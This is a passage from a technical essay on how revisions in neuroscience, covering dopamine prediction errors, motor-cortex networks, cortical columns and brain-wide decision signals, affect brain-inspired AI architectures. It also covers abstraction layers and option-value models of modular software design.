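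Suppose a module has six links to other modules. If neuroscientists develop a better account of its inner workings, developers can keep all six links. If neuroscientists decide that the module is really two, developers have to assign each link to one half or both, and then work out what the halves send each other.

### A subtraction inside the dopamine circuit

To calculate a temporal-difference (TD) error, the brain would have to subtract the value it expected a moment ago from the value it expects now. *Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit* (Mesa, 2026) reports that Naoshige Uchida's group at Harvard has traced this subtraction to two types of cell. The group paired an odour with direct stimulation of dopamine axons in mice, because a natural reward would also have activated many other parts of the brain. Certain cells in the striatum came to respond to the odour, and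 when the group stimulated them, the dopamine cells fired a burst and then received delayed inhibition.

A burst followed by inhibition amounts to a subtraction. If the striatal cells report a value of $V_t$ at step $t$, the dopamine cells produce roughly

$$V_t - V_{t-1}$$

so a value that runs 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 produces an output of 0, 0, 1, 0, 0. Making the burst slightly weaker than the inhibition would discount later rewards, as $\gamma$ does in the TD formula. Untrained mice responded in the same way, so the circuit apparently doesn't have to learn the operation.

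This finding would change little outside the component that calculates the error. A developer could feed that component one stream of values and have it store the previous value, instead of supplying both values from outside. The actor and the critic would still receive the same number. Kauê Costa, a neuroscientist who did not take part, told Mesa that other brain regions might have contributed because the mice were awake.

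### What dopamine means

The same circuit is at the centre of a dispute about whether its output is a TD error at all. On the standard account, an animal learns to look forward from a cue and estimate how likely a reward is. Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, proposed that it looks back from a reward and asks which cue came before. The two can differ greatly. If a tone precedes every reward but only one tone in ten brings a reward, the forward association is 10% and the backward one is 100%. An animal that stores the backward association can still make predictions, using Bayes' rule:

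$$P(\text{cue} \to \text{reward}) = P(\text{cue} \leftarrow \text{reward})\,\frac{P(\text{reward})}{P(\text{cue})}$$

In Jeong and colleagues' model, ANCCR, dopamine marks events whose causes are worth learning. The model reproduces many of the classic results that had supported the TD error, so they designed eleven tests for which the two accounts predict different results. They measured dopamine release in the mouse nucleus accumbens, which is part of the striatum.

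In one test, untrained mice received drops of sugar water at random moments, 12 seconds apart on average. A prediction error should start high and fall slightly as the mice come to expect sugar in that place. Instead, the dopamine response rose in every mouse. The mice had licked eagerly from the first drop, so they weren't just learning to like sugar. In another test, sugar came 3 seconds after a tone until the mice had learned the delay, then 9 seconds after it. With $\gamma = 0.9$ per second, the value of the tone should fall from 0.73 to 0.39. The mice learned to wait, but the dopamine response to the tone didn't change significantly.

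Uchida's group replied with a different experiment in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning* (Qian, Burrell and colleagues, 2025). They taught mice that water followed odour A 75% of the time. They then gave one group extra water without warning and another group the same extra water after a new odour, C. In both groups, the chance of water was 75% on trials with odour A and 50% on trials without it. The backward association was also the same in both, so a theory based on either measure alone should predict the same results for both groups.

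In the mice, however, unannounced water reduced both licking after odour A and the dopamine response to it. Announced water left the licking unchanged and reduced the dopamine response much less. A TD error can explain this, because the response to odour A is the difference between the value just after the odour and the value just before it. Unannounced water makes the wait between trials more valuable, so odour A is less of an improvement. When odour C announces the water, the time without an odour is less valuable than when the water is unannounced, so odour A remains a larger improvement.

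This also answers one of Jeong and colleagues' tests, in which extra unannounced rewards weakened the response to a tone. They had noted that a TD model would predict no change if it covered only the time between tone and reward. Qian and colleagues extended the model to the time between trials, but a version that kept perfect time between trials wrongly predicted a fall in both groups. The defence of the TD error therefore depends on what situation the animal believes it is in. The accompanying commentary in *Nature Neuroscience*, *What dopamine teaches depends on what the brain believes* (2025), concludes that the results reaffirm the TD account. For a developer, the results move the difficulty to the link that describes the current situation to the critic.

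The challengers have since reported new evidence in *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* (Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues, 2026). Mice learned that tones A and B were each followed by sugar half the time. The experimenters then stopped rewarding tone A, and the mice came to ignore it. Mice normally relearn the tone within a few trials once the rewards return. But mice that had first spent several days receiving rewards only after tone B relearned tone A much more slowly. If the memory is that tone A comes before rewards, every reward without tone A weakens that memory. In the rival models, mice assign the unrewarded trials to a new context, so the old memory should already have been protected when the tone B sessions began.

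The dispute was still open in mid-2026. Vijay Namboodiri, who proposed ANCCR, told Mesa that the two-cell circuit does not "totally rule out" his model. If ANCCR proved correct, the BIF could keep its dopamine arrow, but developers would have to rewrite both the component that sends the signal and the actor and critic that learn from it.

### More than one message in the dopamine pathway

Even if the TD account is right about the nucleus accumbens, dopamine may signal something else in other brain areas. In *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025) trained mice to go to a left or right port depending on whether they heard mostly low or mostly high tones. In the ventral striatum, which includes the nucleus accumbens, dopamine followed reward much as the TD account predicts. In the tail of the striatum,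 at its rear end, dopamine followed the mouse's movements towards the side opposite the recording site.

The tail signal shrank as the mice learned, and it was smaller when a mouse had just made the same choice for the same sound. When white noise replaced a familiar sound, the signal grew. Rewards that were larger or smaller than expected had no significant effect. Greenstreet and colleagues concluded that it is an action prediction error, the difference between the action taken and how strongly the animal's habits predicted it. In a simple version, with $p(a \mid s)$ as the predicted probability of action $a$ in situation $s$, the error is

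$$\delta^{\text{action}} = 1 - p(a \mid s)$$

A mouse that goes left for low tones 90% of the time produces an error of 0.1 when it does so again. If it goes left for white noise, for which it has no preferred side, the error is 0.5. Learning from this error strengthens whatever the animal keeps doing, whether or not it is rewarded. Stimulating dopamine release in the tail of the striatum as mice made a choice biased them towards that choice, while the same stimulation in the ventral striatum didn't. In Greenstreet and colleagues' model, this system can't learn from reward by itself, but it can turn actions the reward system has already learned into habits.

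This adds to the older account without replacing it, but it affects the design. Yamakawa's example treats the substantia nigra pars compacta, a group of dopamine cells, as one uniform circuit with one output, labelled "TD error". According to Greenstreet and colleagues, cells in its middle part signal reward errors, while cells in its outer part project to the tail of the striatum and respond to movement. This finding about what the signal means is therefore also a reason to split the circuit in two.

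Other results suggest that a single number carries too little information. *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains* (Costa, Shimbo and colleagues, 2025) found that dopamine release in rats also tracked errors in predicting cues that had no value. *Dopamine neuron ensembles signal the content of sensory prediction errors* reports that the pattern of firing across a small group of dopamine cells identified which event the rat had mispredicted. If other regions use that pattern, the link has to carry a list of numbers, and every receiver has to learn to decode it.

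### Connections missing from the textbook circuit

In the classical description of the cortex, signals from the thalamus enter layer 4, pass to layer 3 and leave through layer 5. Granier and colleagues describe several routes that later work has added. An electron-microscope reconstruction of a column of mouse cortex confirmed a strong direct path from layer 4 to layer 5. Another study found a path from layer 5 back up to layers 2 and 3. In 2013 Constantinople and Bruno showed that the thalamus can activate layer 5 directly. When they silenced layer 4 in rats with a drug, cells in layer 5 still responded to sensory input.

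An existing HCD remains acceptable when the BIF gains a connection, because an HCD needn't use every connection in the BIF. But the new connection weakens the case for choosing that HCD over others. For example, a one-way chain of four circuits allows only one assignment of a four-step function. Adding a return link from the last circuit to the first allows four assignments, because the sequence can then start at any circuit in the loop.

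Removing a connection from the BIF would be worse, since any diagram that relied on it would no longer match. The new routes may also matter for what the circuit computes. In Yamauchi and colleagues' diagram, layer 4 computes how well each possible state of the world explains a new observation, and layer 5 receives the result. If the observation also reaches layer 5 directly, layer 5 may be doing part of that computation.

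### Redrawing the motor map

In the 1930s the surgeon Wilder Penfield began stimulating patients' motor cortex during operations and noting which body parts moved. Textbooks turned the results into a continuous map of the body, from the toes at the top of the brain to the face at the side. Gordon, Chauvin and colleagues found that the map has gaps (*A somato-cognitive action network alternates with effector regions in motor cortex*, 2023).

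Researchers scanned seven adults at rest, for about 3 to 30 hours each, and looked for places in the brain whose activity rose and fell together. The areas for the foot, hand and mouth were each largely independent. Between them were three regions whose activity rose and fell together, and in step with a network involved in controlling actions. All seven adults had this pattern, and once the researchers knew what to look for, they also found it in averages from the three largest brain-scanning projects.

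Two of the participants also performed 25 different movements in the scanner. The in-between regions responded to many kinds of movement, and in a separate task they were more active while people planned a movement than while they made it. Gordon and colleagues suggest that the motor cortex contains two interleaved systems, one for precise movements of particular body parts and one for planning whole-body actions.

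Later work mostly supports the division. *Spatial and Functional Organization of the Somato-Cognitive Action Network* (Sadiq and Waugh, 2026) found that the planning regions were 3.4 times as active during a cue as during the movement. *Parkinson's disease as a somato-cognitive action network disorder* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined the network's role in the disease. According to Nature Asia (2026), magnetic stimulation was twice as effective when doctors aimed it at this network instead of at regions for specific movements. This is stronger evidence for the boundary than scans alone, but it doesn't establish what the network computes.

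A design with one motor module would need two, and signals about goals would go first to the planning module. Scans can't show how to connect the modules, because regions can be active together without a direct connection. The outer boundary of the motor cortex may also be uncertain. *A probabilistic map of motor and cognitive functions*, a meta-analysis of 4,325 sites that surgeons had stimulated, concludes that areas outside the traditional motor cortex can also initiate movement.

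### Whether a cortical column is a unit

Neuroscientists have argued for much longer about the boundaries of the cortical column. In 1957 Vernon Mountcastle reported that cells stacked vertically in a cat's touch cortex tended to respond to the same kind of stimulation. He proposed that these columns of cells were the basic units of the cortex, and researchers soon found columns in the visual cortex too.

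Critics accept that the columns exist but doubt that they do anything as units. In a 2005 review, Jonathan Horton and Daniel Adams called the column a structure without a function. Some squirrel monkeys have columns that separate input from the two eyes and others of the same species don't, with no known effect on their sight. In the mouse's visual cortex, cells respond to edges at particular angles, but cells that respond to different angles are mixed together.

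The Thousand Brains Project, whose Monty software has a learning module for each supposed column, goes further than Mountcastle by claiming that one column can model a whole object. Its first argument is that a column can predict what it will sense next only if it combines features with movement and location, which amounts to having a model of the object. Its second is that columns could agree more easily about a stable object than about features that change with every movement. These arguments explain why such columns would be useful, but they aren't measurements showing that such columns exist. The project acknowledges that it doesn't know exactly what the "whole objects" would be in the primary visual cortex.

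Connection maps give the project some support. Granier and colleagues describe the same basic wiring patterns recurring across cortical areas and mammalian species, and suggest that one algorithm may underlie them. But a repeated circuit need not be self-contained, and where one repeat ends and the next begins may be a matter of choice. If columns turn out not to be units, Monty will still recognise objects, but its module boundaries will no longer have a biological justification.

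### Decisions all over the brain

These revisions all leave intact the idea of a module with a specific job. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues, 2025) challenges that idea more. The International Brain Laboratory, the collaboration behind the paper, set out to record the entire mouse brain during one task, because earlier studies had mostly recorded where researchers expected to find something. Twelve laboratories used 699 probes in 139 mice, covering 279 brain areas. They recorded 621,733 units, of which 75,708 were clearly single neurons and some others were clusters of neurons.

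A pattern appeared on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse turned a wheel to bring it to the centre. Signals about the pattern's side were fairly selective, and only 0.5% of neurons responded to the side when other variables were held constant. These signals reached the visual part of the thalamus in about 34 milliseconds, the primary visual cortex in about 42, and some midbrain and hindbrain areas after 100 or more. Just before the mouse moved, more regions carried signals about its choice, with some of the strongest in the hindbrain, midbrain, thalamus and cerebellum. Activity related to the coming movement and responses to reward both appeared almost everywhere. In *Neuropixels 1536 Channel Quad Base probe reveals brain-wide communication*, Chang, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026) likewise read details of mice's licking movements from more than 20 regions.

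Not every region with decision-related activity necessarily helps to decide. Meshulam and colleagues' method of reading out choices doesn't separate them from correlated variables, such as which side the pattern is on. They also cite experiments in which silencing a region with decision-related activity had little effect on behaviour. Some regions may receive a copy of the decision and use it for something else. The visual system, for instance, could use it to tell a moving object from an eye movement. Béna and Goodman's warning that activity can track a function without causing it applies here.

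The recordings are a reason for designers to distrust an HCD in which one component decides and the others receive no signal about the decision until the muscles move, but they don't justify giving up on separate components. A cautious change would be to send the chosen action to many modules, which requires new links but doesn't change what each module does. Testing whether the decision itself is shared would require experiments that disable regions across the brain as systematically as this one recorded from them.

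### A test of the global workspace

If information about a decision is so widespread, something must coordinate it, and the global workspace is one proposal for what does. In 2025, supporters of the workspace theory and of a rival, integrated information theory, published a joint test of predictions they had agreed on in advance. Integrated information theory identifies consciousness with a network's ability to influence itself and places it mainly at the back of the cortex, while the workspace theory gives a central role to the prefrontal cortex, at the front.

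In *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) showed 256 people clearly visible faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. Researchers who backed neither theory collected the data with brain scanners, magnetic sensors and, in 34 patients, electrodes inside the skull.

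The workspace theory made three main predictions:

- The prefrontal cortex should hold what people are conscious of. Electrodes there distinguished faces from objects about 70% of the time, compared with over 95% at the back of the brain, but the direction a face was pointing was mostly missing.
- The prefrontal cortex should respond strongly when an image appears and again when it disappears, because both events update the workspace. The second response was generally absent.
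- Prefrontal and visual areas should synchronise. The team found some synchronisation that depended on the content of the image.

Integrated information theory also had trouble, because the sustained synchronisation it predicted within the back of the cortex did not appear. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* notes that the missing prefrontal response is hard to blame on insensitive equipment, since the same sites responded strongly when images appeared. It adds that the team declined to name a winner and that workspace supporters have published their own interpretation. Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026) have set out further tests in monkeys and mice in *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*.

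Ferrante and colleagues distinguish each theory's computational core from its proposed location in the brain, and they tested the location. An engineer who connects networks through a shared code has borrowed only the core, so the results give no evidence on whether that code helps a robot combine sight and language. The results matter to an engineer who builds a prefrontal module, routes every conscious detail through it and updates it whenever something disappears, because those choices rest on the parts of the theory that did badly in the tests.

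Separating the two also has a drawback. Ferrante and colleagues point out that theorists could answer unwelcome data by changing the location and keeping the core. A designer can do the same, but the brain then provides less evidence for the design. A finding about the prefrontal cortex can support a workspace only if a different finding could have counted against it.

### Whether anatomy is the firmer half

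The Whole Brain Architecture approach treats anatomy as the more stable part of a BRA, so developers can discard an HCD and keep the BIF. The dopamine dispute fits this arrangement because both sides accept that dopamine axons run from the midbrain to the nucleus accumbens but disagree about what the signal means. The conserved wiring patterns that Granier and colleagues describe also suggest that the broad wiring plan won't change much as anatomists study more areas and species.

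Anatomical revisions have mostly added connections, too, and an added connection leaves old diagrams permissible. A new meaning can make an old one wrong.

The finer divisions are much less settled, and the BIF depends on them because the number of uniform circuits depends on the number of cell types. According to Granier and colleagues, Sst cells, a familiar class of inhibitory cells, include subtypes that connect to different targets, and one of these subtypes carries a strong error-correction signal in part of the mouse cortex. A study of primates separates the cells of layers 2 and 3, while a study of the whole mouse cortex treats them as one class. Under Yamakawa's rule that each uniform circuit sends one kind of message, the set of interfaces changes each time anatomists split a type.

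Researchers also use functional evidence to draw the anatomical map. Gordon and colleagues divided the motor cortex mainly by its activity, and Greenstreet and colleagues' recordings are a reason to divide a group of dopamine cells that the BIF example treats as one. A developer therefore can't assume that only the HCDs will change and not the BIF.

Coarse anatomy, such as the route from the cortex to the striatum or from the midbrain to the nucleus accumbens, is therefore the most likely to last. But a map that coarse leaves a designer too many choices, and anatomists are still revising the finer details that would narrow them.

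## Abstraction layers between neuroscience and code

Developers can't wait for neuroscientists to settle the finer details of the brain, but they can design a system so that each revision to the neuroscience affects only a few parts. Software engineers face the same problem when customer requirements or hardware change, and they usually handle it with an abstraction layer, a stable description that other parts of the system can rely on while the details behind it change.

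### Hiding the decisions that will change

In *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, Parnas (1972) compared two ways of dividing a small indexing program. The program takes lines of text, forms every rotation of each line by repeatedly moving the first word to the end, and lists all the rotations alphabetically. For example, it turns "brain maps change" into "brain maps change", "change brain maps" and "maps change brain".

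Most programmers would draw a flowchart and turn each step into a module. Four modules would read, rotate, sort and print the lines, and a fifth would control them. All five would work on the same tables in memory, so all five would depend on how the tables are laid out. Parnas instead listed the decisions that were likely to change and designed each module to hide one of them, an approach called information hiding. For example, one module stores the lines, and other modules get a character from it by specifying the line, word and position. Parnas then traced five likely changes through both designs.

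| What changes | Modules affected, one module per step | Modules affected, one module per hidden decision |
|---|---|---|
| Format of the input | 1 | 1 |
| Keeping all the lines in main memory | all | 1 |
| Packing of characters in memory | all | 1 |
| Using an index instead of storing the rotations | 3 | 1 |
| Sorting everything at once | at least 2 | 1 |

The two designs could produce the same running program, but they differ in what each programmer has to know. Hiding details inside modules makes the modules call each other constantly, which slows the program down unless a tool merges their code.

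Parnas also admitted a mistake that shows why an interface should specify only what other modules need. The rotation module's interface specified a fixed order for the rotations. No other module needed that order, and requiring it ruled out a simpler program that produced the rotations already sorted.

In a brain-based design, the decision likely to change is a claim about the brain, such as "these axons carry a reward error" or "this area is one region". Hiding the claim inside one module keeps the rest of the software from relying on it. Parnas could put module boundaries wherever they would contain a change, but a designer who copies the brain takes them from anatomy, and those boundaries may not isolate the claims most likely to be wrong. A wiring map also resembles a flowchart more than a list of decisions likely to change.

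### The layers of a brain reference architecture

The brain reference architecture (BRA) format keeps the anatomical boundaries and separates different kinds of claim within each one. Yamakawa (2022), in *BRA Data Preparation Manual*, sets out what a designer records for a component:

- **Anatomy:** the circuit, and the circuits its axons reach.
- **Requirement:** what the rest of the system needs the component to do.
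- **Capability:** what the circuit can do because of how it works.
- **Interface:** the inputs and outputs, with a separate entry for what the output means.
- **Implementation:** the calculation, written in pseudocode.

The Whole Brain Architecture Initiative explains the difference between a requirement and a capability with two groups of inhibitory cells that suppress each other. Whichever group receives the stronger input silences the other, so the pair works as a switch. Switching is a capability because the pair does it wherever it sits in the brain. Choosing an action is a requirement, which the pair can meet if its two inputs represent two possible actions and its output reaches a circuit that can carry them out.

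Suppose neuroscientists decide that the region chooses what to look at, not what to do. The designer rewrites the requirement and the meanings of the signals but keeps the capability. If neuroscientists find instead that the two groups don't inhibit each other, the capability is wrong, and the designer has to find another way to meet the same requirement.

The designer also explains in writing how the layers fit together, such as how the implementation produces the capability and how the capability supports the requirement. The spreadsheet has columns where a language model assesses these explanations. After a revision, the explanations help a developer find other entries to reconsider.

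The evidence is strongest in the anatomical layer. The spreadsheet rates each connection's credibility from 0 to 1, based on how closely the circuits in the publication match those in the entry and on details such as the publication, species and measurement method. If a paper describes a connection from a whole region and the designer needs one from a small part of it, the designer marks the part with "<". The functional layers rest mostly on the designer's own reasoning, with references where available.

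Designers also cannot always revise one layer alone. The manual calls for each uniform circuit to have a unique output meaning and for designers to merge circuits that send the same meaning, so a new meaning can require a change in the anatomical layer.

### Fixing the messages instead

The Thousand Brains Project makes the opposite choice, fixing the message format and leaving the inside of each module free. It expects to go through several implementations that all follow the same core principles. The BRA depends on the broad wiring of the brain staying fixed, while the Thousand Brains Project depends on the form and meaning of a message staying fixed.

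*Modular-integrative modeling* (Senden, van Albada and colleagues, 2023) describes an arrangement between these two, developed in the Human Brain Project, a large European research programme. Each module runs in a container, a sealed software environment with its own programming language and libraries, and publishes its output under a named topic. Other modules get the output by subscribing to the topic, so their code doesn't have to identify the program that produced it.

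Senden and colleagues describe an example with six modules: a visual scene, a movable eye and four brain components. A saliency detector publishes a map of the places most likely to attract attention, a target selector picks one, and a third component moves the eye there. A fourth identifies the scene from the successive glimpses. Developers could replace the saliency detector with a more realistic model without changing the target selector, as long as the new model published the same kind of map. The researchers say they chose modules for engineering reasons, and that the approach doesn't require the brain itself to be neatly modular.

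### One revision in three designs

Greenstreet and colleagues found that dopamine in the tail of the striatum carries an action prediction error, not a reward prediction error. This finding is a useful test of an abstraction layer between neuroscience and code.

A robot's action system might have seven components: a state estimator, a reward sensor, a critic, an actor, a tail module, a dopamine component and an action selector. The actor and the tail module both score actions, and the selector combines their scores. In the original design, the critic, the actor and the tail module all learn from the reward error. After the revision, the tail module has to learn instead from the action prediction error, which is 1 minus the probability, based on the robot's habits, of the action it took.

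This interface has the old meaning of the error built in. To save time, the programmers had the dopamine component send out the reward, the present value and the previous value as one record. The critic, the actor and the tail module each calculate the error from these by subtraction. The new error also needs the action and its predicted probability, so the programmers add both to the record. That changes the layout, and they have to rewrite the dopamine component and all three receivers, even though the discovery has nothing to do with the critic or the actor.

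*BRA layers.* The designer divides the dopamine circuit in two and assigns the new half's output the meaning "action prediction error". The new half sends axons to the tail of the striatum and needs a copy of the chosen action and the tail module's prediction as inputs. The developers write one new component and rewrite the tail module. The critic and the actor still receive a reward error from the old component, so they don't change. The new component might inherit a capability from the old one, since both compare an event with a prediction, but someone would have to check that the cells work this way.

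Under Monty's fixed protocol, messages describe features, objects and goals, so a teaching signal has to stay inside a module. The developers might put everything except the state estimator into one action module that receives descriptions of the surroundings and sends out goals. The revision would then change only the inside of that module. They would write one new part and rewrite one old one if the module is well organized, but they may have to rewrite four if it isn't. They could also ignore the finding, and the module would still follow the protocol.

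| | Meaning built in | BRA layers | Fixed protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing components to rewrite | 4 | 1 | 1 to 4, all inside one module |
| New components to write | 0 | 1 | 0 or 1 |
| Messages between modules to redefine | 1, with three receivers | 1, with one receiver | 0 |
| Entries about the brain to revise | none on record | 2 circuits, 3 connections and the functions of 2 components | none required |

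These counts come from an invented robot, and a better programmer would get better results from the built-in design. For example, sending the tail module a separate record would leave the critic and the actor unchanged. This also hides the decision, but only after somebody has noticed that it needs hiding. The BRA design also requires the most documentation. The designer has to look for anatomical evidence for both new inputs and may not find any.

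The worst outcome in any of these designs is an unnoticed change in what a signal means. A reward error can be negative, but this action error always lies between 0 and 1. If the tail module received the action error but kept its old learning rule, it could raise an action's score but never lower it. The program would report no fault because the module would still receive one number of the right type.

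In *Semantic Dependencies and Modularity of Aspect-Oriented Software*, Costa Neto, Ribeiro and colleagues call this kind of dependency semantic coupling. They studied a web system for registering health complaints, in which separate code automatically wrapped almost every operation of a central class in a database transaction. A new operation would get a transaction even if it didn't need one. Deleting the wrapping code would make the operations that relied on it fail, but the compiler would report no error.

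Their remedy was to write down each such dependency as a design rule that the programmers on both sides agree to follow. The BRA's entry for output meaning can serve as such a rule. But the spreadsheet's automatic check on a component's outputs tests only whether they follow known anatomical connections, so someone still has to test whether the number in the running program has the meaning given in the entry.

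### When a boundary moves

Gordon and colleagues' division of the motor cortex is harder to accommodate. Suppose a motor module is linked to six other modules, and developers split it into one module for precise movements and one for planning. Each of the six links could go to either new module or to both, which allows $3^6 = 729$ arrangements. The two new modules could also be linked to each other in one direction, the other, both or neither, which brings the total to 2,916. Tracing axons would rule out most of these arrangements.

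In the design with built-in meanings, the developers may have to rewrite the motor module and all six neighbours. They may have to change about as many modules in the BRA design, because modules that sent a signal to the motor module must now send it to the right destination, and modules that received one signal may have to combine two.

The layers help so little because they all depend on how the brain has already been divided into circuits. Every entry in a BRA belongs to a circuit, and the spreadsheet fills in more than 20 columns from the circuit's identifier alone. Every part therefore depends on the list of circuits, just as every part of the flowchart version of Parnas's program depends on the shared tables. A uniform circuit consists of one type of cell in one region, so splitting a region in two also splits its circuits.

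Developers can keep some of the work. The general requirement, to carry out planned movements, can stay at the top of the functional hierarchy with two components beneath it instead of one. Code that controls the hand can move into the module for precise movements. The automatic check will mark any output that no longer follows a connection on the map, so developers at least get a list of what to repair. If a new boundary runs between existing uniform circuits, developers only have to regroup the circuits. A finer map makes this more likely, but it also has more connections for anatomists to establish and revise.

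A fixed protocol can make the repair unnecessary. Neighbouring modules keep exchanging the same messages with one motor module, whether or not its developers divide it internally. But the module boundaries then no longer match the ones neuroscientists recognise. To make them match, the developers have to split the motor module in two and decide which messages go to each, although the message format can stay the same.

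MacCormack, Rusnak and Baldwin note in *The Impact of Component Modularity on Design Evolution* that people often argue modular designs make future changes easier, even when nobody has specified those changes in advance. In brain-based designs, modularity does make it easier to accommodate unexpected neuroscience findings about what happens inside a module, but it helps much less when the findings change where the boundaries between modules should be.

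### What a replaceable module is worth

Layers take work to set up, and whether that work pays off depends on how often developers will want to replace a module and how much they gain when they do. Carliss Baldwin and Kim Clark, then both at Harvard Business School, treated the chance to replace a module as a financial option, meaning a right to do something without an obligation to do it. In their book *Design Rules* (2000), the net option value of module $i$ is

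$$\text{NOV}_i = \max_k\Big\{\sigma_i\sqrt{n_i}\;Q(k) - C_i\,k - Z_i\Big\}$$

Here $k$ is the number of new versions the developers try, and they keep the best one only if it beats the existing module. The module's technical potential, $\sigma_i$, describes how widely the results of redesigning it vary, and $n_i$ is its size, counted in design choices. This variation grows only with the square root of size, because good and bad choices partly cancel out. $C_i$ is the cost of each attempt. $Z_i$ is the cost that the replacement imposes on other modules, which Clark and Baldwin (2002), in *The Option Value of Modularity in Design*, call the module's visibility.

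*The Fundamental Theorem of Design Economics* (Clark and Baldwin, 2002) describes $Q(k)$ as the expected result of the best of $k$ parallel attempts. If results follow a normal distribution centred on the existing module and a failed attempt counts as 0, the first four values of $Q(k)$ are 0.40, 0.68, 0.89 and 1.05. Each extra attempt adds less than the one before.

Suppose the robot's tail module has four design choices ($n = 4$), with $\sigma = 5$ and a cost of 2 per attempt. Then $\sigma\sqrt{n} = 10$.

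| Attempts | Expected gain | Cost of attempts | Value before $Z$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 2 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 6.8 | 4 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 8.9 | 6 | 2.9 |
| 4 | 10.5 | 8 | 2.5 |

Three attempts are best. If no other module has to change, the option is worth 2.9. In the design with the old meaning built in, the developers also have to rewrite the critic and the actor. At 1.5 each, $Z$ is 3 and the value drops to −0.1, so they would do better to keep the old module. The discovery and the module are the same in both cases, so the difference in value comes entirely from the two rewrites.

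The formula slightly understates the value here, because it subtracts $Z$ even when every attempt fails and the neighbours don't need to change. Subtracting the 3 only when the developers adopt a new version makes two attempts worth about 0.75.

Baldwin and Clark value a whole design by adding up the values of its options and subtracting the cost of creating the modular architecture. Six modules worth 2.9 each would justify spending up to about 17 on the layers. In *The Structure and Value of Modularity in Software Design* (2001), Sullivan, Griswold and colleagues applied the theory to Parnas's indexing program, and their results agreed with his conclusions.

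Splitting a module has a different price from replacing one. Gamba and Fusari (2009), in *Valuing modularity as a real option*, give the payoff from splitting a design into $J$ modules as

$$\max\Big\{V - \sum_{j=1}^{J} C_j - C_s(J),\; 0\Big\}$$

where $V$ is the improvement in the design's value, $C_j$ is the cost of building module $j$, and $C_s(J)$ is the cost of working out the rules that let the modules work together. This last cost is zero for a single module and usually grows with the number of modules. Suppose dividing the motor module would add 10 and each half costs 3 to build. If agreeing on the links costs 2, the division is worth 2. If six links take a lot of sorting out and the cost is 5, the developers lose 1 by dividing the module and should leave it whole. In this model they also can't switch over until every new module is ready, though a simple hand-written stand-in for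 one half might be enough to begin with.

Two of the assumptions fit brain-based designs badly. One is that attempts are independent, which $Q(k)$ requires. The Whole Brain Architecture Initiative encourages designers to keep several functional diagrams for the same region, which gives them more than one attempt with little extra work. But three diagrams based on the same wiring map share its errors, so their real value is lower than the formula gives.

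The theory also assumes that developers can decline a change. An engineer who only wants a capable robot can ignore any discovery that doesn't improve performance, but a designer who has promised a biologically plausible system has to make the change even when its value is negative. For that designer, $Z$ is a recurring cost of keeping up with neuroscience, and reducing it matters more than the formula suggests.

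### Objections to the layers

The programmer Joel Spolsky argued in 2002 that every non-trivial abstraction leaks some of the details it is meant to hide. A phone's location service hides whether a position came from satellites or phone masts, but the dot on the map will jump if the masts give less frequent updates. Modules that simulate brain regions have the same problem with timing. Senden and colleagues point out that modules running at different speeds may act on outdated messages, even if every message has the right form and meaning.

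They responded by making the hidden detail explicit. A coordinator announces each step of simulated time and waits for every module to report that it has finished before starting the next. Within a step, each module can divide time as finely as its calculations require. This works for leaks that developers know about, but each fix adds a requirement to the interface, which slightly limits how the modules behind it can be implemented.

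**People who know a product's parts can miss a change in how those parts fit together.** In a 1990 paper, Rebecca Henderson and Kim Clark studied makers of the machines that align patterns on silicon wafers. Kasper Instruments had about half the market for machines that pressed the patterned mask against the wafer. The next generation of machines left a tiny gap between mask and wafer. The parts were much the same, but the gap changed how they had to work together. Kasper's engineers examined a successful machine from Canon and dismissed it as a copy of their own. Henderson and Clark argued that a firm's teams, habits and communication channels come to mirror the product's existing structure, so its engineers stop questioning that structure.

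Brain-based design can fail in the same way, since contributors mostly specialise in one region at a time. The BRA is partly protected because its wiring is set out in a document that people compare and revise. For instance, when researchers joined the hippocampus and amygdala datasets, they had to reconcile two different divisions of the same region. A fixed protocol is more vulnerable. A developer who builds modules for Monty has no occasion to ask whether cortical areas pass inferences upwards rather than prediction errors, because every module is built on that assumption.

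**A layer that survives every finding may no longer constrain the design.** The link to the tail of the striatum could have any of these labels:

1. a number;
2. a teaching signal;
3. a prediction error;
4. a reward prediction error.

Greenstreet and colleagues' result contradicts an interface that labels the dopamine signal "a reward prediction error", but not one that labels it "a prediction error" or "a number". A designer who had written "a number" would never have to revise the label because of new dopamine research, but that label gives a programmer no guidance from the brain. Parnas wanted interfaces that exclude as few programs as possible, whereas someone who copies the brain to narrow the search for a good design wants interfaces that exclude as many as the evidence allows.

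In *Towards a Category-theoretic Comparative Framework for Artificial General Intelligence*, De los Riscos, Corbacho and Arbib (2026) describe an agent's architecture by its modules, their connections, their inputs and outputs, and the kinds of knowledge the agent can hold, but leave out the algorithms. They compare this to a car assembly line, where the order of the stages is fixed but either a worker or a robot can tighten the wheel bolts. The description covers several very different designs for general intelligence, but it is too general to determine which programs count as examples of a given architecture. They therefore added a separate layer of constraints, such as equations that a program has to satisfy.

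A brain-based design can borrow the idea by putting the general label in the interface that other modules rely on and the specific claim in a layer that developers expect to revise. The BRA already comes close to this. Several conflicting diagrams can share one anatomy, and the initiative keeps a common diagram for functions it considers highly reliable, such as coordinate systems. The objection is serious for a fixed protocol with free interiors, because developers don't have to record a specific claim. It is weaker against the BRA, provided that designers fill in the specific entries and the software follows them. If only the general labels reach the code, the biology does not affect how the software works.

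**Trained modules come to depend on behaviour that the documents don't describe.** In their 2015 paper "Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems", D. Sculley and colleagues at Google summed up the problem as "changing anything changes everything". If a model learns from many inputs and one of them changes, the best weights for all the others may change too. Improving one part can therefore make the whole system worse. Suppose a robot's distance module reads 10% short, and its braking module has learned to brake at a reading of 4.5 metres, when the true distance is 5 metres. If developers install an accurate distance module, the robot will brake at a true distance of 4.5 metres, half a metre too late.

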